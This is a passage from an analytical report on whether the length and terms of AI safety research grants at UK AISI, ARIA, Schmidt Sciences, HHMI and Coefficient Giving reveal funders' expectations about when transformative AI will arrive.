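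The article's date is also misleading, because the awards are at least nine months older. Cummings published it on 2 March 2026, but UK AISI's *Grants*, which advertises a June 2025 webinar, already describes the 20 projects as under way. Dating the awards to March 2026 would match them with the wrong forecasts and place them after ARIA's change of course instead of before it.

The same page describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, again paid monthly in arrears. The planned timetable is roughly eight to ten weeks from the first application to a decision. A funder might decide quickly because it expects advanced AI soon, or because it is a new institute that wants results to show for its first budget.

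| Programme | Length | Size | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, funded directly by UK AISI | 4–6 months | £50,000 to £1 million | Recommended length; range in the call |
| Alignment Project in general | 6–24 months | £50,000 to £1 million | Recommended length; range in the call |
| Alignment Project, first 60 grants | Unknown | About £450,000 | Total divided by number of projects |
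| ELLIS Institute's grant | 2 years | Unknown | One actual grant |
| Four Canadian projects | At least 1.5 years on average | Up to $165,000 a year | Length inferred from the total; upper limit on size |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Unknown | Up to £200,000 | Upper limit |
| Challenge Fund | Unknown | £50,000 to £200,000 | Range in the call |

### How ARIA planned Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million. It originally aimed to show that people could use powerful AI with mathematical guarantees of safety in places where mistakes are dangerous, such as an electricity grid. Experts and AI systems would write a precise model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI system would then propose how to run the grid and supply a proof that its proposal met the specification, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof.

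The programme had three parts. One would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would develop AI systems to use those tools, and the last would apply the results to real problems. ARIA funded each part in phases, with very different terms.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with the mathematical theory behind its tools. *Safeguarded AI Clarification questions* gives a first-year budget of up to £3.5 million and an expected 10 to 16 awards, or about £220,000 to £350,000 each. These awards ran until September 2025. ARIA planned to decide in March 2025 whether to fund a second year. Existing recipients would have to submit new proposals and newcomers could also apply, so a second award to the same recipient would have been a renewal, not a later stage of the first grant.

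*Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's next call for proposals, offered much longer support. In February of that year, the agency sought three to six teams to turn the theory into software, with £14.2 million in total funding. Projects would last 27 or 30 months depending on the type of software, but ARIA would decide after the first 12 months whether each team should continue, so the committed term was closer to one year.

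ARIA planned to give the programme's largest single award, £18 million or almost a third of the budget, to one organisation for the machine-learning part. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A separate call from June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), scheduled the machine-learning work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, when the whole programme would end.

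Universities couldn't host the £18 million project directly because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its governance and security requirements, but they could create or join a new non-profit to host it. Under a narrow definition of "academic", an award of £9 million a year for long-term technical research would therefore have lowered the programme's academic share, for reasons unrelated to how slowly universities work.

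### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

ARIA never made the award. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every leading AI model over the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models, not a single surprise.

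Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. The winning team was supposed to develop certain AI capabilities, and he now expected many of these to appear soon without ARIA's help. The agency's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop the selection immediately. Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

The interview appeared on 28 November 2025, but the decision was probably made several weeks earlier. Dalrymple recalled that applications were close to closing when it was made, and the deadline was 1 October. Forecasts from about September 2025 are therefore the relevant comparison.

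By his reasoning, ARIA's project could lose its value as soon as AI companies developed the same capabilities, which could happen much earlier than transformative AI. This differs from the idea that research is worthless if it finishes after transformative AI arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ARIA first saw a 30% chance that companies would get there before its own team could deliver, and then raised its estimate to 80%. The chance that ARIA's work would be needed would have fallen from 70% to 20%, making the project worth less than a third as much. A project can therefore become a poor investment even if its funder still expects transformative AI to be many years away.

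ARIA's expectation of faster AI progress made one two-year project much less attractive, but it made another, the tools, more attractive. Better AI models can write more proofs, which makes a reliable way of checking those proofs more useful. Dalrymple also thought that AI companies could use the tools to train their models, because a program that checks a proof for every case is harder to fool than a set of tests.

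### What changed after the cancellation

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the money would make this work more ambitious and speed up delivery. But the programme was still due to finish at the end of 2027, as in the June 2025 call, and its total budget was still £59 million.

Existing projects were also largely unaffected. ARIA announced on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the contracts, funding and objectives of the teams building the tools would stay the same. It dropped a planned second phase of work on applications such as energy and transport, but let the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. It also considered extending a few of the best ones, so it may have made some grants longer after its timeline had shortened.

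The new applications would be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple explicitly linked this choice to a shorter timeline, saying that ARIA needed to have an impact sooner and that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical systems. A team can test secure software in weeks, while getting permission to let an AI system manage part of an electricity grid might take years.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published on 20 May, offered £20 million. The agency planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build software with proofs of its security, and one "red team" to try to break it. Each blue team would receive about £2.5–3.5 million for 10 to 15 months.

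| Work | Call | Funding | Planned awards | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2024 | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | 10–16 | About 1 year | September 2025 |
| Software tools | February 2025 | £14.2 million | 3–6 | 27 or 30 months, with a decision after 12 | Autumn or end of 2027 |
| Machine learning (cancelled) | June 2025 | £18 million | 1 | 2 years | End of 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | May 2026 | £20 million | 3–6 blue teams and 1 red team | 10–15 months | November 2027 |

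On their own, the lengths in the last three rows fit the simple theory. ARIA offered up to 30 months in early 2025, realised that AI was advancing faster than expected, and then offered no more than 15 months in 2026.

The programme's fixed end date of November 2027 explains this fall just as well. Thirty months was about all the time left when the software projects were due to start in June 2025, and two years were left by January 2026. The cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, 15 months before the end date, and teams that joined later would have as little as ten months. New projects would have been this short even if ARIA had not changed its view since 2024 of when advanced AI would arrive.

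The theory awards also don't suggest that ARIA's grants were getting shorter. They lasted only about a year, although the programme had more than three years to run when it began. After the cancellation, ARIA offered new teams nearly all of the remaining time, so its commitments covered a larger share of the time available.

A fixed end date may not be the whole explanation, because ARIA also makes short awards in other programmes. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), from a separate programme on trust between AI agents, offers £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months, with potential for renewal. Comparing the first calls of ARIA's AI programmes with those of its programmes in unrelated fields could show whether it treats AI differently. A consistent gap would be better evidence of this than the fall within Safeguarded AI.

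The programme was also due to end soon enough, in 2027, that ARIA didn't need to move the end date unless it had come to expect transformative AI extremely soon. Under the constant-chance model, a two-year project has an 87% chance of finishing before transformative AI if the funder's median is ten years away, and still has a 76% chance if the median is five years away.

Annual funding per team may have increased. The software call provided roughly £1–2 million a year per team, depending on how many teams ARIA funded, while a 15-month cybersecurity award provides £2–2.8 million a year. But ARIA expected the cybersecurity teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing every eight weeks, on average. That could come to nearly £1.3 million a year, enough to account for the whole difference. Annual funding may therefore be higher only because this kind of research uses a lot of AI.

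ARIA made a clearer change to how far ahead it decides what teams will work on. It planned to review the software teams once, after 12 months. The cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a piece of software, one week for the red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target, which ARIA must approve. ARIA said in the call that AI will greatly expand the size of the systems that teams can verify, so it wants to keep adjusting its goals.

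So a team can have 15 months of funding but only eight weeks of settled plans. This gives a funder that is unsure how fast AI will advance much of the advantage of short grants, because the team can abandon a target that has become too easy. The team also has enough security to hire people. A database that records only start dates, end dates and amounts would not show any of this.

### Other reasons for the change

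Ammann attributes the new plan both to faster progress and to a lower chance that countries would agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematical safeguards. The original programme was partly meant to build support for such an agreement. With an agreement less likely, ARIA preferred to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. A funder could reach that conclusion whether it expected advanced AI in five years or in 25.

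In another announcement on the programme's main page, ARIA cited a hope that it now considered disproved, that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. This is related to the pace of progress but mostly concerns what companies do with their models.

The leadership also changed. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, replaced him as director. Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive. She had previously led a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that used mathematical proofs to protect vehicles, including a helicopter, from hackers. Dalrymple had cited that work as a model before she arrived, so her appointment may not have caused the move into cybersecurity, but it could have contributed.

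ARIA expects rapid change, but it still seems to want its work to be useful after the end of 2027. Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends, and wants to work out who will maintain the tools. She also mentions a possible further call for applications in 2027. One of her open questions is whether the best AI models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

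### What a grant list would show

A list of ARIA's grants would contain very little evidence of the cancellation. ARIA never awarded the £18 million, so the list couldn't include it as a grant that ended early or wasn't renewed. The moved money would appear, at most, as larger or additional awards for tools.

The list would, however, include the grants to the teams that wrote proposals for the £18 million project. A coder would find up to five grants of three and a half months each, none of which led to the next phase, and might conclude that ARIA's timeline had shortened. That would be correct, but these grants are bad evidence for it, because ARIA chose their length before it changed its mind and never intended to fund more than one of the teams afterwards.

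## Grant terms at science philanthropies

Private foundations can set the length of their grants more freely than public agencies can, so their terms should better reflect their preferences. Schmidt Sciences is a useful case because it funds both AI safety and unrelated science. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded it in 2024. It supports astrophysics, climate research and biology as well as AI, and helps fund the Alignment Project.

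### Three promised years and one committed year

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, which funds technical research on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. It offered two tiers of funding, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, and was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier. Projects in both tiers could last one to three years.

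The three-year upper limit isn't surprising, since American university grants typically last three years. Applying the same limit to a $200,000 project and a $5 million one is less usual, because larger university grants tend to be longer. A team that wins $5 million has to spend about $1.7 million a year. A funder might set a uniform limit because it is in a hurry and would rather pay for more people than more time, or because it uses the same template for all its calls.

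Schmidt Sciences commits to only one year of a three-year award at a time. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that it funds large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants. It expects to pay for later years, but that funding is "not assured" and depends on how well the team meets the goals in its proposal.

If the funder wants at least a 70% chance that a grant will end before transformative AI arrives, the constant-chance model puts the median arrival at least 5.8 years away for a three-year grant and at least 1.9 years away for a one-year grant. Someone who used the promised three-year term might therefore conclude that Schmidt Sciences doesn't expect transformative AI before the 2030s, while the committed one-year term would rule out almost nothing.

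The one-year commitment is also not good evidence of urgency. NSF releases money for its continuing grants in steps too, whatever the subject. Schmidt Sciences gives administrative reasons for its own system, saying that it can respond quickly to changing local conditions and that a gift letter usually involves less paperwork than a grant agreement. It also describes yearly payment as its practice for large scientific projects in general. If it pays astronomers in the same way, we can't infer its view of AI from the one-year commitment.

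Schmidt Sciences may pay several years of a postdoctoral researcher's costs in advance if a university can show that it must have that money in hand before it can advertise the position or hire someone. It mentions French law as an example of such a requirement. If a three-year, $3 million award included a postdoc who costs $100,000 a year, the first payment might be $1.2 million instead of $1 million. The extra $200,000 would reflect French employment rules, not a belief that advanced AI is further away.

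No-cost extensions are harder to get at Schmidt Sciences than at NSF. Schmidt Sciences decides case by case and asks applicants to propose work they can finish in the stated time. This is mild evidence that it cares when the results arrive. The evidence would be stronger if it granted extensions more generously in fields where AI timing doesn't matter.

Someone working from a list of payments could easily record the three yearly gifts as a one-year grant with two renewals, even though the second and third gifts would not have required a new competing proposal.

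### The same funder's other calls

Schmidt Sciences ran a separate call in 2026 for research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It sought methods for detecting when a language model is deceiving people and for steering it away from deception. Applicants could request $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, and the length did not depend on the budget. Yearly funding could therefore range from $100,000 to $1 million, depending largely on what applicants proposed.

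The interpretability programme is a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment if it shows signs of progress. This lets the funder test the whole field before spending most of the money, without having to keep individual projects short.

A third call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, concerned the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents. Schmidt Sciences managed the call for a group of funders that also included Google DeepMind and ARIA. Grants could last at most two years instead of three, though the larger awards were the same size as those for interpretability. The lower limit could reflect a shorter time horizon or a compromise among funders. ARIA's own programme on trust between agents offers no more than 18 months.

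The wording on later payments was looser too. The trustworthy AI programme "anticipated" future years of funding, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation says they "may be awarded", depending on progress "among other factors". This makes it easier for a funder to stop funding a successful project because AI companies have already solved the problem, which is close to why ARIA cancelled its £18 million award. A funder could also stop because a partner had left or its budget had shrunk. The change in wording may also just reflect a lawyer's caution.

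Comparing these calls with the same funder's other programmes helps to separate its habits from its views on AI:

| Programme | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI, smaller tier | Up to $1 million | 1–3 years |
| Trustworthy AI, larger tier | $1–5 million or more | 1–3 years |
| Interpretability | $300,000 to $1 million | 1–3 years |
| Multi-agent safety, smaller tier | Up to $300,000 | 1–2 years |
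| Multi-agent safety, larger tier | $300,000 to $1 million | 1–2 years |
| Humanities and AI, smaller tier | $100,000 to $299,999 | 1–2 years |
| Humanities and AI, larger tier | $300,000 to $800,000 | 1–3 years |
| Freshwater research | $33 million for four teams | 5 years |

Schmidt Sciences' humanities programme funds joint projects between humanities scholars and AI researchers. These projects would probably have some value even after transformative AI arrives, yet their grants are still capped at three years. The cap therefore looks more like the funder's usual limit for open calls than a judgement about how much time is left for safety research.

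Schmidt Sciences, however, is funding freshwater research for two years longer than an AI safety project with a similar yearly budget. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards $33m for Global Freshwater Research* describes four teams that will study the world's water supplies for five years. Each team will receive an average of about $1.65 million a year, about the same as a $5 million AI safety project over three years.

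This is the best evidence in the table for a shorter time horizon in AI safety, but it isn't strong. One of the water teams will do fieldwork at high-altitude sites in places including the Himalayas and the Andes, which is hard to fit into three years, while an AI experiment may take a week. Even a funder that expected transformative AI in 2100 might therefore give the water researchers more time.

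The awards from the 2026 trustworthy AI round would show which grant lengths the funder chose within its limits. It planned to notify applicants in the summer but does not seem to have announced the results. Even when results are announced, they may not include grant lengths. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 from the 2025 round to study motivated reasoning in language models, but gives no length, so the grant could be $300,000 for one year or $100,000 a year for three.

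Schmidt Sciences' statements about AI are better evidence of how soon it expects advanced AI than its grant terms are. It is considering grouping projects on the oversight of superhuman systems to speed up progress. Its research agenda argues that people already use AI for tasks that humans can't directly check, and that the gap between what AI is used for and what humans can check will widen. These statements suggest some urgency, although a system can be superhuman at particular tasks long before AI transforms the economy.

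### AI2050 fellowships got longer

AI2050 is a Schmidt Sciences fellowship programme, launched in 2022, that supports individual researchers. Fellows imagine a world in 2050 in which AI has been hugely beneficial, and propose research that would help to bring it about. This exercise makes sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2048, so the programme's name isn't a forecast of when it will arrive.

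The early fellowships lasted two years. In 2023 Schmidt Sciences offered early-career fellows up to $300,000 each over that period. It kept the two-year term for the next group (Schmidt Sciences, 2024) but later announced funding over three years (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports that the 2026 fellowships also last three years.

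| Year | Fellows | Total | Length | Average per fellow per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | Up to $12 million | 2 years | $240,000 |
| 2025 | 28 | More than $18 million | 3 years | $214,000 |
| 2026 | 28 | Up to $16 million | 3 years | $190,000 |

The averages are approximate because two of the totals are upper limits, and because senior and early-career fellows may receive different amounts.

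The funder lengthened its grants by half, but it seems unlikely that it now expects advanced AI to arrive later, which is what the simple theory would imply. It made the change between December 2024 and November 2025, a period in which ARIA concluded that AI was advancing faster than it had expected. Eric Schmidt said in the 2025 announcement that AI was "underhyped", especially its potential to benefit humanity. That isn't a prediction of when transformative AI will arrive, but he doesn't sound as if he now expects it later.

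The budget suggests a more ordinary explanation, that Schmidt Sciences kept the yearly cost of a cohort about the same and added a third year. The 2024 and 2025 cohorts each cost about $6 million a year. Schmidt Sciences may have wanted to give new professors more time to build a research group. It hasn't said so, but most of the early-career fellows in 2025 were assistant professors.

The longer term also has a large effect on the academic share, because nearly all the 2025 fellows work at universities or academic institutes. One exception is Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI. With a three-year cut-off, none of the 2024 fellows' money would count as multi-year academic funding, but nearly all of the 2025 money would. With a two-year cut-off, there would be almost no change.

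Only some of this money belongs in a study of AI safety funding. The 2025 fellows include Dawn Song of Berkeley, who is working on AI that can prove its code is secure, but also a chemist building an AI system to do chemistry and a researcher who wants AI to reason about history. Fellows can also get additional money for collaborations and computing. Anyone classifying the grants should record this money as an addition to the fellowship, not a renewal.

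### Why some science funders give seven years

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American philanthropy that supports biomedical scientists, has lengthened its investigators' appointments from five years to seven. HHMI makes long appointments because it wants scientists to try things that may not work, a reason that doesn't involve AI. Applying the 70% rule to HHMI would therefore be misleading. The change would raise its implied minimum median for transformative AI from 9.7 years to 13.6.

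*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of HHMI investigators with those of similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists to test whether this kind of support changes what scientists do. HHMI tolerated early failure, rewarded long-term success and gave its scientists a lot of freedom to experiment. NIH grants had short review cycles, predefined deliverables and renewal rules unforgiving of failure.

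A direct comparison would be unfair because HHMI picks people who are already exceptional. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they used propensity-score weighting: they estimated from each scientist's observable record how likely HHMI was to appoint someone like that, then gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists who closely resembled HHMI's choices.

They combined this with difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HHMI investigators went from two highly cited papers a year before their appointment to five afterwards, while the comparison group went from two to three. The estimated effect would be two papers a year, because the investigators would probably have gained one without the appointment, as the comparison group did.

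Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI investigators produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than the comparison group. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of inquiry. This matters for the argument about risk because they could have used the more generous appointment to do more of the same work.

These methods can't fully remove the effect of selection. Difference-in-differences removes any constant advantage, such as always writing better papers, but HHMI tries to choose people who are about to do something important. Its reviewers may have seen a promising idea in an application before the idea affected the scientist's publication record. That scientist might have pulled ahead of the comparison group even with an NIH grant. Only something like a lottery among equally qualified candidates would rule this out.

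Even if the whole effect is real, it may not come from the length of the appointment. HHMI investigators also had more freedom and more lenient reviews, and the appointment itself brings prestige. A seven-year grant with strict yearly targets might have little such effect. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants had no clear effect on professors' willingness to take risks overall.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use an economic model to explain why reviews matter so much. Funders can't directly observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky the project was, so they can't tell whether a project failed because the idea was bold or because the scientist didn't try very hard. Rewarding only success encourages scientists to work hard, but also to choose safe projects. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* similarly argues that biomedical investigators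 respond rationally when renewals favour publications over replication.

Schmidt Sciences says it wants its AI safety programme to support ambitious and risky research, and it asks applicants to explain what people would learn if the project failed. But it makes each later year of funding depend on progress towards the goals in the original proposal, which is closer to the NIH system than to HHMI's. A researcher who discovers in the first year that the plan was wrong may worry about saying so, unless the reviewers treat that discovery as progress.

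The case for long grants therefore depends on how scientists respond to the threat of losing their funding, and a funder can accept it without having any opinion about AI. A funder that expects transformative AI soon must also weigh the benefits of risk-taking against the chance that the results will come too late. If its median forecast is three years, a seven-year project has only a 20% chance of finishing in time. A binding seven-year grant from a funder that had thought carefully about AI timing would be some evidence that its median isn't three years, even though the same grant from HHMI is not.

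## Grant terms at effective-altruist funders

Effective-altruist funders discuss when they expect advanced AI more openly than public agencies and science philanthropies, so their grants can be compared with their staff's expectations. Coefficient Giving is the best test case. Some of its leaders wrote in 2026 that they had come to expect advanced AI sooner. If grant length followed these expectations, its grants should have become shorter.

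### What Coefficient Giving's staff expect

In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) mentions that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. The organisation also wanted to prepare for the chance that AI could automate most of today's knowledge work "in just a few years". Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, concerns catastrophic harm that AI could cause soon, with "in the next 15 years" as an example. Its programme page for bringing people into the field, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, still refers to "the coming decades".

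These phrases are consistent with each other, since something that could happen within a few years could also happen within 15, and none of them includes a probability. But someone who read only the last page might well conclude that Coefficient Giving was in no hurry.

Individual staff members have been more specific. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Every year he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and it kept going. Rosenfeld (2026), the deputy director for global catastrophic risks, told his friends and family in *A personal letter on transformative AI* that his best guess was that the world was about to change radically. He cites his former colleague Ajeya Cotra's view that AI might surpass the best human experts at any computer-based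 task by the early 2030s, and he finds a much earlier date plausible. However, he expects the events of the scenario *AI 2027* to happen later than 2027.

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from around September, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that their own AI timelines had shortened. The reasons were rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and daily experience with AI. The post adds that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. The grantmaking head is uncertain about this, but thinks most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if transformative AI comes late.

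None of the three gives a median date, so these statements show which way their beliefs moved but not what date they came to expect. One team, led by Claire Zabel, plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across timelines. An average over all the organisation's grants would mix the two approaches.

### Calls for projects of up to two years

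The technical call offered $50,000 to $5 million per grant, with individual projects typically lasting six months to two years. For governance work, Coefficient Giving usually prefers to give new recipients one or two years of funding at first. A third call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, also had a usual maximum of two years.

| Call | Size | Length |
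|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | 0.5–2 years for a single project |
| AI governance, closed January 2026 | $200,000 to $2 million a year | 1–2 years for a first grant |
| AI for forecasting and reasoning, closed February 2026 | $100,000 to $1 million | 0.5–2 years |
| Capacity building, open in March 2026 | About $300,000 on average | Often several years |

The last row is less reliable than the others because it comes from *Open call* (2026), a summary that UC Santa Cruz wrote for its researchers.

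By the 70% rule applied earlier to Schmidt Sciences, a two-year grant implies a median at least 3.9 years away, which is compatible with nearly everything Coefficient Giving's staff have written. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving also gives a reason for the short first grant that doesn't involve AI timing. It wants more evidence of a project's success before it considers a renewal, possibly a larger one. Two-year grants also seem to be an old habit, since Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to Future of Research, which had nothing to do with AI, lasted two years.

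The technical call was also open to new professors who needed start-up money for a laboratory, including people still looking for a faculty job. Someone who applied in April 2025 might not open a laboratory until 2026 or graduate a doctoral student until after 2030. A funder confident of transformative AI by 2028 would have little reason to make this offer, unless it mainly wanted to influence what new professors work on in their first year or two. The offer fits the call's second aim, to find safety techniques that still work when AI is far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy expected this to require fundamental research.

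Open Philanthropy previously made five-year awards to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and paid for doctoral fellowships. The change from five years to two could partly reflect changes in the field rather than shorter timelines. According to Berger's letter, so few people worked on AI safety at first that the organisation mostly funded training and early research centres, and gave them a lot of freedom. A new centre needs a longer commitment than a project with a defined result. The technical, governance and forecasting calls don't advertise five-year awards. However, the two-year figure in the technical call applies only to single projects, so a start-up package or general support could still last five years.

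The forecasting call closed in early February 2026, and less than three weeks later Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the whole forecasting fund and would support fewer projects than planned. Those projects are unlikely to be renewed, and a grant list won't show that the fund's closure was the reason. Anyone who counted them as ordinary non-renewals would mistake the closure of one programme for evidence of when the funder expects advanced AI.

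### Larger grants after timelines shortened

Coefficient Giving's best-documented recent awards are no shorter than its earlier ones. In 2026 its staff recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. That was more than double what Epoch had received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years, and it raised the annual average from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, got $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.

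By the 70% rule, the Epoch grant would imply a median at least 5.8 years away, but the funder's head of AI grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive soon. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, because that person gives no median, but anyone who relied on the grant's length would have missed the change in beliefs.

The post explains why a funder in a hurry might make large multi-year grants. Organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. If Epoch wants to triple its capacity, three years of guaranteed funding may help it hire this year. A long grant may then be a way to get results sooner, although under the simple theory it would suggest that the funder expects to wait for them.

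Grant size may be a poor measure of urgency. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. This growth was faster than expected by its chief executive, Berger, who had warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

But the organisation's biosecurity grants grew almost as fast, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, and its grants for global health and farm animal welfare are also growing significantly. It is expanding its grants partly because it expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create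 $370 billion in philanthropic assets. A funder that expected this money would have a reason to help its grantees grow now even if it thought transformative AI was 20 years away.

The share of its money going to AI is more informative, because it removes growth common to all causes. AI made up about a third of the organisation's giving in 2025, and will make up about half in 2026 if it reaches $1 billion of the $2 billion that Smith reports. That suggests AI has become a higher priority, and shorter timelines are a plausible reason. Berger gives another reason, which is that by early 2025 better AI models had made safety experiments more useful, and the main obstacles to progress had become money and talent rather than a lack of good research ideas.

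The organisation has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, staff took 12 days from their first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to start an institute. By comparison, applicants to the 2025 technical call were promised an answer to a short first application within two weeks and a decision roughly two months after the full proposal.

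Decision speed depends less than grant length on the kind of recipient, which makes it a better sign of urgency in that respect. But the funder chose to publicise the 12-day grant as an example, and it would want a faster process anyway because staff time is the main limit on its giving. Using speed as a measure would require application and decision dates for all proposals, including rejected ones.

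### A trend line through 107 grants

In 2022 an analyst on a paid work trial at Epoch fitted a straight line to the inflation-adjusted sizes of 107 of Open Philanthropy's AI grants. The line fell by about $257,000 a year. Someone might take this to mean that the funder was becoming more cautious or switching to shorter projects.

However, the date of a grant accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in size (R² = 0.004). The slope is also very uncertain, with a standard error of $417,000 a year. Its 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of about $950,000 a year to a rise of about $430,000, so the data don't show whether grants were getting larger or smaller. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep more than half the time.

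A few very large grants can tilt a straight line fitted to grant sizes. A commenter suggested using the logarithm of each amount, which would measure percentage changes instead of dollar changes. This was probably good advice, because the analyst then found that the sizes clearly didn't follow a normal distribution but might follow a lognormal one.

Even a better fit wouldn't show when funders expect advanced AI, because the analysis used total amounts and ignored grant length. It would count a change from $3 million over five years to $2.4 million over two as a fall in size, although the yearly amount would have doubled from $600,000 to $1.2 million. A change in the mix of recipients could also have affected grant sizes. The lack of a trend doesn't show that beliefs stayed the same either, because a funder can revise its timeline without shortening its grants, as Epoch's renewal shows.

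The analyst also fitted a line to the total amount granted each year from 2015 to 2021. It rose by $9.3 million a year and had a much higher R² of 42%, but it used only seven data points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The line was a poor guide to later spending, as Coefficient Giving's AI portfolio grew by $183 million between 2024 and 2025.

A single large grant may also distort averages from recent years. Berger reports $157 million across more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The mean grant in 2025 was therefore below $785,000. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million in November 2025. If that grant is part of the total, it makes up 23% of the money, and the other grants average at most about $610,000.

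### Six months at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are much smaller. The 327 grants that Bergal and colleagues reported for January 2022 to April 2023 averaged about $37,000. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported 141 grants worth $5.36 million from May 2023 to March 2024, an average of about $38,000. The average barely changed even though the fund's acceptance rate fell from 37% to 19%.

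The main list in the later report has 111 grants with award dates from May 2023 to March 2024, not counting seven that the report describes separately. A few are for biosecurity or community groups, but most concern AI safety. The descriptions give these lengths:

| Stated length | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| 1–3 months | 14 |
| 4–5 months | 17 |
| 6 months | 26 |
| 9 months | 1 |
| 12 months | 13 |
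| None | 40 |

The 71 grants with a stated length have a mean and median length of six months, and none lasts longer than a year. The other 40 grants account for 36% of the money. Some of them cover travel costs or work already done, for which a length would make little sense. Even if all 40 lasted a year, the mean across all 111 grants would rise only to 8.2 months.

By the 70% rule, a six-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund implies a median at least about one year away, compared with 3.9 years for a two-year grant from Coefficient Giving. The two funders have partly divided the work between them, so this difference doesn't show that the fund's managers expect transformative AI sooner. The governance call asks projects that need less than $200,000 a year to look for money elsewhere first, and the Long-Term Future Fund specialises in grants of that size. The funders also weren't independent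 of each other. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and Asya Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy. The fund began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023.

A shortage of money is a more plausible reason for the fund's short grants, but it was probably not the main one, because grants barely lengthened once the shortage eased. In July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve, about one month of spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar, so it could hardly promise anyone two years of support. Stated grant lengths averaged 5.6 months from May to September 2023, when the fund's standards were rising to their peak, and 5.9 months from January to March 2024, when it had more money again.

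Recipients' plans and the fund's own habits probably matter more. Several of the three- and four-month grants let researchers continue projects begun at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and so followed its calendar. The fund also seems to plan in six-month periods, since its managers have explained their standards by describing what they would fund at various amounts "per 6 months".

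The fund gave two doctoral students, Hunar Batra at Oxford and Cole Wyeth at Waterloo, one year of funding each for degrees that take several years. It was therefore willing to support work that takes years to finish, even though it didn't commit to funding all of it.

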